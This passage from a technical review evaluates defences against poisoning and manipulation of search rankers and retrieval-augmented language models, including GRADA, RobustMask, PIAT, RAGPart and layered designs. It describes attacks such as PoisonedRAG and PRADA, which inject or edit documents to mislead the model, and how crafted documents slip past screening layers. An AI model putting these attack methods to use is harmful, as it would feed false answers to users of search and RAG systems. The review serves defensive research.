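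*GRADA* (2025) instead demotes documents that resemble few of the others retrieved. This often catches adversarial documents because their writers design them to resemble the query rather than the other retrieved documents. However, it may also demote a page with the only correct answer, and a group of coordinated pages can keep one another ranked highly by being similar. *GRADA* also reports that a competing method, which keeps only keywords, gave much worse answers when nobody had attacked the documents.

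When a language model reads the results, demoting a document far enough has much the same effect as removing it, because the system passes only the top-ranked documents to the model. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes defences that push suspicious documents below that cutoff. A person reading the results could still find them on the second page.

The operator could also send uncertain cases to human reviewers. Kumar and Sahaym describe a version of the cost rule with this third option, although their main tests don't use it. Suppose missing an attack is five times as bad as removing an original, and a review is a fifth as bad as removing an original. The rule would then pass documents whose corrected probability of manipulation is below 0.04, remove those above 0.8, and send the rest to reviewers.

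At 19 flags per list, nobody could review every flag as searches happen. A detector that doesn't use the query makes review easier because it needs only one decision per document. If RoBERTa flagged 1.6% of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, reviewers would have about 140,000 to check, and they could start with those that often reach the top ten.

The system can also save work by ranking the candidates before filtering them. A cross-encoder such as MiniLM scores each document separately, so removing one doesn't change the scores of the others. The RoBERTa detector can then start at the top of the list and stop once ten documents have passed. This gives the same first page as filtering all 1,000 candidates, but the detector would usually check only ten or eleven. This method wouldn't work for a ranker that compares documents with one another.

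### What to monitor

The operator of a live search engine doesn't know which documents are adversarial. *GuardRAG* could report how many poisoned documents its filter removed because the experimenters had put them there. An operator can take a similar measurement by adding known adversarial documents to a private copy of the candidate lists and running the detector on it. The added documents should include examples of new attacks as they appear.

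The operator should also regularly compare the rate at which the detector would remove documents already judged relevant with the rate for all documents. A large gap, like the one for the classifiers that see the query, is a warning sign that overall accuracy would not show.

Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a random sample of flagged documents. If about 15% of flags are right, a sample of 200 gives an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that analysts of computer intrusions should examine false positives as closely as real intrusions. Reviewers of flagged documents could do the same. They might find that most wrong flags come from product lists or pages by non-native writers, which the search operator could exempt or add to the training data.

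Reviewers should also check a sample of unflagged documents from the top ten, because checking only flagged documents won't find the manipulated ones the detector missed. The operator can leave the filter off for a small random share of searches and have people rate filtered and unfiltered results without knowing which is which. This comparison measures the filter's effect at the real rate of manipulation, including on queries that nobody has attacked.

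## Protecting a ranker when the attack is not known in advance

Classifiers trained on one attack missed most passages from the others. An operator who can't predict the next attack could instead build a detector that relies less on particular attacks, train a ranker whose scores are harder to manipulate, or change how the system retrieves documents.

These options have been tested in different ways. In some experiments, researchers edit an existing document and check whether a re-ranker places it higher, as on the 2023 benchmark. In others, they inject a whole passage into a collection for retrieval-augmented generation and count the attack as a success if the language model gives the wrong answer. The results of these injection tests depend on the language model as well as the ranking. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran the same 15 attack scenarios on five language models, and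 the attack succeeded in 46.7% of them with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. A defence's success against injected passages is therefore weak evidence that it would work against edited documents in re-ranking.

### Broader training and combined scores

The simplest option is to train the classifier on more families of attack. Variety seems to have helped the detector of machine-written text trained on 27 language models, but apparently nobody has run the equivalent test on ranking attacks. Adding families should do little harm to ordinary searches, since the classifiers trained on three attacks, without the query, removed few relevant passages. The approach fails if the next attack belongs to a new family.

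Combining weak scores needs fewer examples. Spamicity and acceptability scores catch different attacks, but at their published thresholds, flagging every passage that looks suspicious on either score would flag too many unmanipulated ones. It is not known how many manipulated passages the two scores together would catch at a usable false-positive rate.

A combination of scores can also depend on one of them more than its designer realises. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening layer that gives each document three suspicion scores and combines them. The result depended almost entirely on one score. Documents without the sign that score measures got a combined score of 0 instead of 0.5, and all 500 of them passed. An author who knows how a detector works can write a document to pass it.

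An operator can check whether a detector depends on a single score before deployment by removing each score in turn and measuring the detection rate on every attack family. If the detection rate collapses when one score is removed, the detector effectively relies on that score alone.

### Signals from a language model that reads the results

Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, measures how a language model responds to documents. The detector asks the language model Llama-3.1 8B to summarise five retrieved documents. It then takes three measurements:

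- the activations of the model's last layer, which are numbers the network computes on the way to choosing each word
- an embedding of the summary, which is a vector of 768 numbers that represents its meaning
- TokenSAR, a score based on entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain about the words it is writing

The detector takes the same measurements on ten sets of trusted documents and flags a new set if any of its measurements is unusually far from theirs. It therefore needs trusted documents but no examples of attacks.

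Levi's preliminary study used 100 questions from HotpotQA and passages from PoisonedRAG, a published attack that injects text supporting a false answer. When one, two or three of the five documents were replaced, the detector caught 2,010 of 2,496 manipulated sets, or 80.5%. It caught just as many when the model summarised the documents as when it answered the targeted question, so the defender doesn't need to know which query the attacker chose.

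Levi describes the three measurements as complementary, but the results don't support this. TokenSAR, the entropy measurement, caught 2,010 sets, while embeddings caught 1,972 and activations caught 1,950. The whole detector also caught 2,010, so the other two measurements added no detections. An operator could get the same detection rate from TokenSAR alone, which needs the model's word probabilities but no access to its internal layers.

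The study didn't measure false positives. The printed formula for the threshold can't be right, because with ten reference sets it requires the square root of a negative number. The standard version of the test, Grubbs' test, would put the threshold about 2.18 standard deviations from the average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, each measurement would then wrongly flag about 7% of clean sets. If one set in 1,000 contained an injected passage, only about one TokenSAR flag in 90 would be correct.

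The rate could be much higher for embeddings and activations. The detector measures their distance from the centre of the ten reference vectors. Each reference vector pulls the centre towards itself, so a new clean vector tends to be further from the centre than the reference vectors are. If all the vectors vary independently in many dimensions, it is about 11% further away, which could be enough to make clean documents look suspicious.

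Levi suggests that the signal comes partly from contradictions between the false passages and the true ones, but an edited document in a ranked list often contradicts nothing. For example, the passage about the Stamp Act with a phrase about volcanoes is irrelevant, but it doesn't disagree with the other results. The method also flags a set of documents without identifying the bad one, and it needs a language model to write a summary for every set it checks.

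### The same detector on different collections

Thornton compared detectors on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum and another of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. One detector measured how rare a document's words were in the collection. Another, the query pattern differential (QPD), used search records to measure the share of a document's appearances that were for sensitive queries. A document that appears nine times for sensitive queries and once for ordinary ones has a QPD of 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. A document written for one sensitive query should score close to 1.

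| Detector | False-positive rate | Caught on Wikipedia | Caught on the security forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPD | 0.01% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Rare words | 0.1% | 100% | 66.7% |

Both detectors did worse on the forum. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopaedia but are ordinary in discussions of computer security, so an attack that uses them is harder to detect there.

These results are exploratory and rest on very few poisoned documents. One of the larger gaps Thornton reports also looks unreliable. The rare-word detector's best F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, was 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the forum. The forum score is inconsistent with the table, where the detector caught two-thirds of the poisoned documents with about 68 false alarms, which implies an F1 of at least 0.05.

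The general finding is still credible because perplexity and spamicity also behaved very differently across collections. An operator therefore has to test a detector on the collection it will protect.

QPD needs a long record of searches and a list of sensitive queries. It can't score a new page, and it could flag an honest specialist page that few other queries retrieve. Thornton didn't measure how removing flagged documents would affect search results.

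### Training the ranker on manipulated documents

Adversarial training changes the ranker rather than removing documents from the list. It includes manipulated documents in the training data and penalises the ranker when their scores rise.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, divide a ranker's errors into two kinds. Natural error comes from documents that it puts in the wrong place even without an attack. Boundary error comes from documents that it places correctly but that a small edit could move. Their method, PIAT, reduces both with a loss that has two terms:

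L = λ × L_nat + (1 − λ) × L_adv

L_nat is small when relevant documents score above irrelevant ones. L_adv is small when the ranker gives similar results before and after someone edits part of the list. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between the two losses.

One version of L_adv turns the scores in each list into probabilities and compares them using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. For example, three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an edit raises the last score to 2, they become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the divergence is 0.27. If it raises the score only to 0.2, the divergence is 0.002. Training minimizes this divergence, so the ranker learns to respond less to the edit. This term needs no relevance labels because its target is the ranker's own output for the clean list, so PIAT can also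 learn from unlabelled documents.

Liu and colleagues report that PIAT protected MS MARCO rankings from synonym replacement better than ordinary adversarial training did, while maintaining ranking quality. They prove that boundary error can't exceed the share of documents that some permitted edit would move. But training uses only the edits that a PRADA-style attack finds, so training doesn't guarantee protection against other edits. The paper's definition of an attack doesn't include added sentences.

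A ranker that ignores small changes in wording also ignores honest ones, a drawback that MRR@10 may not show. For example, a furniture shop that changes "settee" to "sofa" might not rank any higher.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two simpler kinds of adversarial training against several attacks on TREC DL 2019. PGD training disturbs the numbers that represent words instead of changing the words. PAT training uses documents made with the PAT attack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in the top-ten test, including for the paper's own method, RobustMask. "Collision" is the fluent version of the attack by Song and colleagues.

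| Ranker | Query added | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| PGD training | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| PAT training | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 30% of words hidden | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

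The paper's caption labels these figures "defense success", but its text describes them as attack success, and only that reading is consistent with its conclusions. The percentages match fractions with a denominator of 41 or 42, so each probably comes from about that many attacks.

Training the ranker on PAT hardly changed PAT's own success rate, from 12 of 41 attacks to 11, but it reduced PRADA's from 33 of 42 to 13. This defence transferred much better than the detectors, since classifiers trained on PAT caught at most 12% of PRADA's passages. A likely reason is that training the ranker weakens its response to particular words, whichever attack adds them, while a classifier only has to recognise PAT's phrases.

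But training against one attack doesn't always protect a ranker against others. PGD training raised the success rate of collisions from 51.2% to 75.6%. It also reduced MRR@10 on clean TREC DL 2019 lists from 0.871 to 0.826, a large loss if most lists contain no attack. The paper doesn't report MRR@10 on clean lists for PAT training, so part of that method's apparent robustness could come from the ranker responding less to everything, including relevance.

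### A guarantee from random masking

RobustMask offers a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every edit within a stated limit, including edits made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee is stricter than the definition of robustness in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which limits only the change in average ranking quality.

It works in these steps:

1. Replace a fixed share of a document's words, chosen at random, with a mask symbol, and score what remains.
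2. Repeat this with many random masks and average the results to get a smoothed score.
3. Rank the documents by smoothed score and find the gap between the tenth and the eleventh.
4. Calculate the largest rise in smoothed score that replacing R words could cause.
5. If the gap is at least that large, no replacement of up to R words can lift a document from below tenth place past the current tenth document.

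The fourth step relies on a simple observation. When a mask hides all the changed words, the original and the edited document look identical and get the same score. Only masks that leave a changed word visible can affect the result. In a document of T words with k left visible, the share of such masks is:

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from T. The table gives Δ for a 60-word passage:

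| Words changed | 30% hidden | 60% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 79.1% | 27.5% |
| 6 | 99.96% | 96.1% | 48.4% |
| 18 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 89.5% |

Scores range from 0 to 1, so the smoothed score can rise by at most β × Δ, where β is the edited document's average score when at least one changed word is visible. The defender doesn't know which words an attacker will choose, so the safe assumption is that β is 1.

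Suppose the tenth document has a smoothed score of 0.62 and the eleventh 0.30, a gap of 0.32. With 90% of the words hidden, changing three words can raise the score by at most 0.275, so the certificate holds. Changing four could raise it by 0.351, which exceeds the gap, so the guarantee covers only three words in 60, or 5% of the passage. With 60% of the words hidden, changing one word could raise the score by 0.40, and there would be no guarantee.

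Liu and colleagues report much stronger certificates, with RobustMask certifying over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of a document. Certifying a 60-word passage against changes to 30% of its words, with 90% of the words hidden, would require a gap of 0.895 between neighbouring documents if β were 1.

The printed theorem allows such results because it multiplies β × Δ by another factor, α, the probability of drawing one particular mask. Δ already includes that probability, so α appears to be a mistake. With six of 60 words visible, α is about one in 50 million, so almost any gap would certify almost any edit. The printed procedure also estimates β from masked copies of the document it receives, which don't contain the attacker's words. The paper's software may differ from its formulas, but the published certificates need to be recalculated with β × Δ and a safe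 value of β before anyone relies on them.

Even a corrected certificate would cover only word replacements. It compares documents position by position, so adding a word at the start shifts every later word and counts as changing nearly all of them. It therefore gives no useful protection against IDEM, EMPRA or CRAFT, which add sentences.

The results against actual attacks don't depend on the theorem. With 60% of the words hidden, RobustMask reduced PRADA's success rate from 78.6% to 33.3% and the success rate of adding the query from 92.9% to 33.3%, without training on either attack. It did less well in the paper's top-20 test, where PAT succeeded in 26.8% of cases, compared with 24.4% against the undefended ranker. The attacks could also change no more than 5% of a document's content, about three words in an average MS MARCO passage, whereas CRAFT adds about 20 tokens.

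Moderate settings barely reduced ranking quality on ordinary searches. On MS MARCO's development queries, MRR@10 fell from 0.343 to 0.340 with 30% of the words hidden and to 0.341 with 60% hidden. An earlier certified method, CertDR, lowered it to 0.319 and works only if the defender knows which synonyms an attacker might use. The paper's table of ranking quality has no row for 90%, the setting that resisted attacks best. This gap is important, since a ranker given six words out of 60 may be hard to manipulate mainly because it has so little text to work with.

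Masking also takes a lot of computing. Liu and colleagues averaged 50, 100 or 200 masked copies of each document. For 1,000 candidates, even 50 copies would mean 50,000 passes through the ranker instead of 1,000.

### Splitting or masking documents before retrieval

Some defences act during the first search, before the candidates reach a re-ranker or language model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such defences for systems that retrieve documents by comparing vectors.

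RAGPart divides each document into N fragments and gives each fragment its own vector. It then averages the vectors for every combination of k fragments, searches with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. An edit in one part of a document affects only some of the combinations.

Five fragments can be combined in threes in ten ways. The paper assumes that averaging dilutes one affected fragment too much for it to matter, but that two are enough to mislead the search. On that assumption, if an edit affects two fragments, the edited document loses the vote, because nine combinations contain at least one of them but only three contain both. If the edit affects three fragments, seven combinations contain at least two of them and the defence fails. The vote therefore protects against short edits in long documents, but not against documents rewritten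 throughout.

RAGMask starts with the documents that an ordinary vector search returns. It hides a few words at a time and measures how much the document's similarity to the query falls. If hiding the words lowers the similarity by at least a set amount, RAGMask leaves them out, recalculates the similarity and ranks the documents again. For example, if hiding one phrase reduces a document's similarity from 0.82 to 0.60, the phrase is suspicious. But in an unmanipulated document, hiding the sentence that answers the query may reduce the similarity just as much.

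Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods with four retrievers on Natural Questions and FiQA. For each of 512 queries, they picked three irrelevant documents at random and edited them to try to get them retrieved. Because they edited existing documents, their tests are closer to the 2023 benchmark than most work on retrieval-augmented generation is. Two of the four attacks were adding the query and rewriting the text with a language model. On Natural Questions, documents edited in these two ways had average perplexities of 119 and 74, compared with 143 for unedited documents, so a perplexity filter would have missed them.

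Both methods reduced the success of all four attacks. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask did less damage to ordinary searches. However, the paper measures that damage by whether at least one relevant document is still retrieved. A defence could lose several relevant documents, or move the best one from first to fifth, without changing this measure.

In the example above, RAGPart stores and searches ten vectors per document, but it does most of its computation in advance. RAGMask needs many passes through the retriever for every query. Neither can recognise a false statement on the right subject. The paper's example is a document saying that the capital of France is Berlin. Such a document really is similar to a question about the French capital.

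Neither method has a published test on a cross-encoder. RAGPart couldn't work with one directly because a cross-encoder produces no separate document vector to average. Masking phrases would be possible, and RobustMask's results suggest it might help.

### Comparing the retrieved documents

To find documents that resemble few of the others, *GRADA* connects each pair of retrieved documents with a link whose strength is:

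w = max(sim(d₁, d₂) − α × [sim(d₁, q) + sim(d₂, q)], 0)

The first part raises the strength of a link when the two documents resemble each other, and the second lowers it when they resemble the query. Suppose two honest documents have a similarity of 10 to each other and 6 to the query. With α at 0.3, their link has a strength of 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 6.4. An adversarial document with a similarity of 12 to the query and 4 to each honest document gets 4 − 0.3 × 18 = −1.4. Because this is negative, it has no links to them.

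Each document then repeatedly passes part of its score along its links, as in PageRank. With ten documents and the paper's usual settings, a document with no links ends with a score of 0.015, while the others average 0.1 if they are all connected.

The experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and other language models, with one poisoned document per question. The system retrieved ten documents and passed the best five to the model. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 55.7% of cases on Natural Questions and 46.5% on MS MARCO. The formula above reduced these rates to 3% and 8.5%. Two ordinary neural re-rankers left them largely unchanged, which is unsurprising because they also reward similarity to the query.

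A version that compared only the documents' vectors was much weaker against PoisonedRAG, reducing the attack's success to 26.1% and 29.0%. On HotpotQA, this version and a similar one using BM25 lowered PoisonedRAG's success by only about ten percentage points, possibly because the pages needed to answer a HotpotQA question can have little in common.

*GRADA* reports minimal loss of accuracy on Natural Questions, but its method assumes that poisoned documents are a minority. Retrieving twice as many documents as the model needs makes a clean majority more likely, but nothing guarantees that the extra documents are clean. Earlier tests of PoisonedRAG injected five documents per question. *GRADA* used one, on the grounds that a system could first find and merge near-identical passages.

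No one has published a test of the method on edited documents in a list of 1,000 candidates. Its penalty on documents that resemble the query could demote the few good answers in such a list, just as classifiers given the query removed many relevant passages.

### Hybrid and layered systems

Thornton recommends hybrid retrieval, which combines vector search with BM25. The tested attack used pairs of documents that had to appear in the top five together. On the security forum, 19 of 50 pairs did so with vector search alone, and none did with hybrid retrieval. BM25 pushed the documents down because the attack had raised their vector similarity without giving them the query's words.

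Documents written with both searches in mind appeared together in all 25 attempts, but the sample had only 2,000 documents, so they faced less competition. Thornton reports success rates of 20% to 44% for this attack because it counts an attempt as a failure if the documents also appear often for unrelated queries. Those extra appearances matter to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but the person who typed the target query still sees the documents.

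The study didn't measure how the combination affected ordinary search quality. The combination adds little protection to a system that already uses BM25 for its first search, as in the 2023 benchmark, because the attack only has to mislead the re-ranker.

Layered designs combine several defences so that one may catch what another misses. After its screening layer, TriShieldRAG re-ranks the retrieved documents by a trust score and then compares the answers of three language models from different companies. Together, the layers reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

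Once the documents could pass the screening layer, however, the remaining layers gave almost no protection. The attack succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 56% for a system with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded in 85% of cases with the defence and 86% without.

Mohanty and colleagues attribute this to the layers' shared evidence. The trust score and the three models all depend on the same retrieved documents, so poisoned text can mislead them together. The models' agreement then reflects what the documents have in common, not whether the answer is true. When poisoned documents filled the results, agreement reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded in nearly 99% of cases.

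Mohanty and colleagues expected the later layers to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were poisoned. In tests on three collections, the limits were 21%, 25% and 56%. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded in 13% of cases when one in five documents was poisoned and in 42% when two in five were. Multiplying the layers' individual failure rates would therefore greatly overstate the protection, as it did for chunk-wise perplexity.

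A layer that uses different evidence should add more. For a search engine, this evidence could be a page's history or the accounts that published it. Tang and colleagues used such evidence to find a network whose articles looked ordinary individually. Nobody has yet measured how much it would add to a text-based defence against ranking attacks.

### Matching the defence to the situation

Random masking has the best evidence of protecting re-rankers from edited documents across several attacks that the defender didn't train on, but only for very short edits. The table shows when the evidence favours each option.

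| Option | What the tests used | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on many attacks | Edited documents in re-ranking | New attacks resemble known ones, and the operator can keep adding examples |
| Combined weak scores | Edited documents in re-ranking; injected passages | Attacks leave crude traces, each score catches different documents, and a flag leads to review instead of removal |
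| Entropy of a language model's output | Injected passages | A language model already reads the results, and the operator has trusted documents for comparison |
| Query pattern differential | Injected passages | The operator has long search records and a list of sensitive queries |
| Adversarial training | Edited documents in re-ranking | The operator can retrain the ranker and expects small changes in wording |
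| Random masking | Edited documents in re-ranking | Edits affect only a few words, and the operator can afford at least 50 passes per document |
| RAGPart | Edited documents in vector search | Edits affect a small part of each document, and there is room for extra vectors |
| RAGMask | Edited documents in vector search | A few words cause most of the rise, and the operator can afford extra work on every query |
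| *GRADA* | Injected passages | Several honest documents agree, and adversarial ones are a small minority |
| Hybrid retrieval | Injected passages | The system relies on vector search, and attackers have prepared only for that |
| Layered design | Injected passages | The layers use different evidence, and attackers don't know how the first one works |
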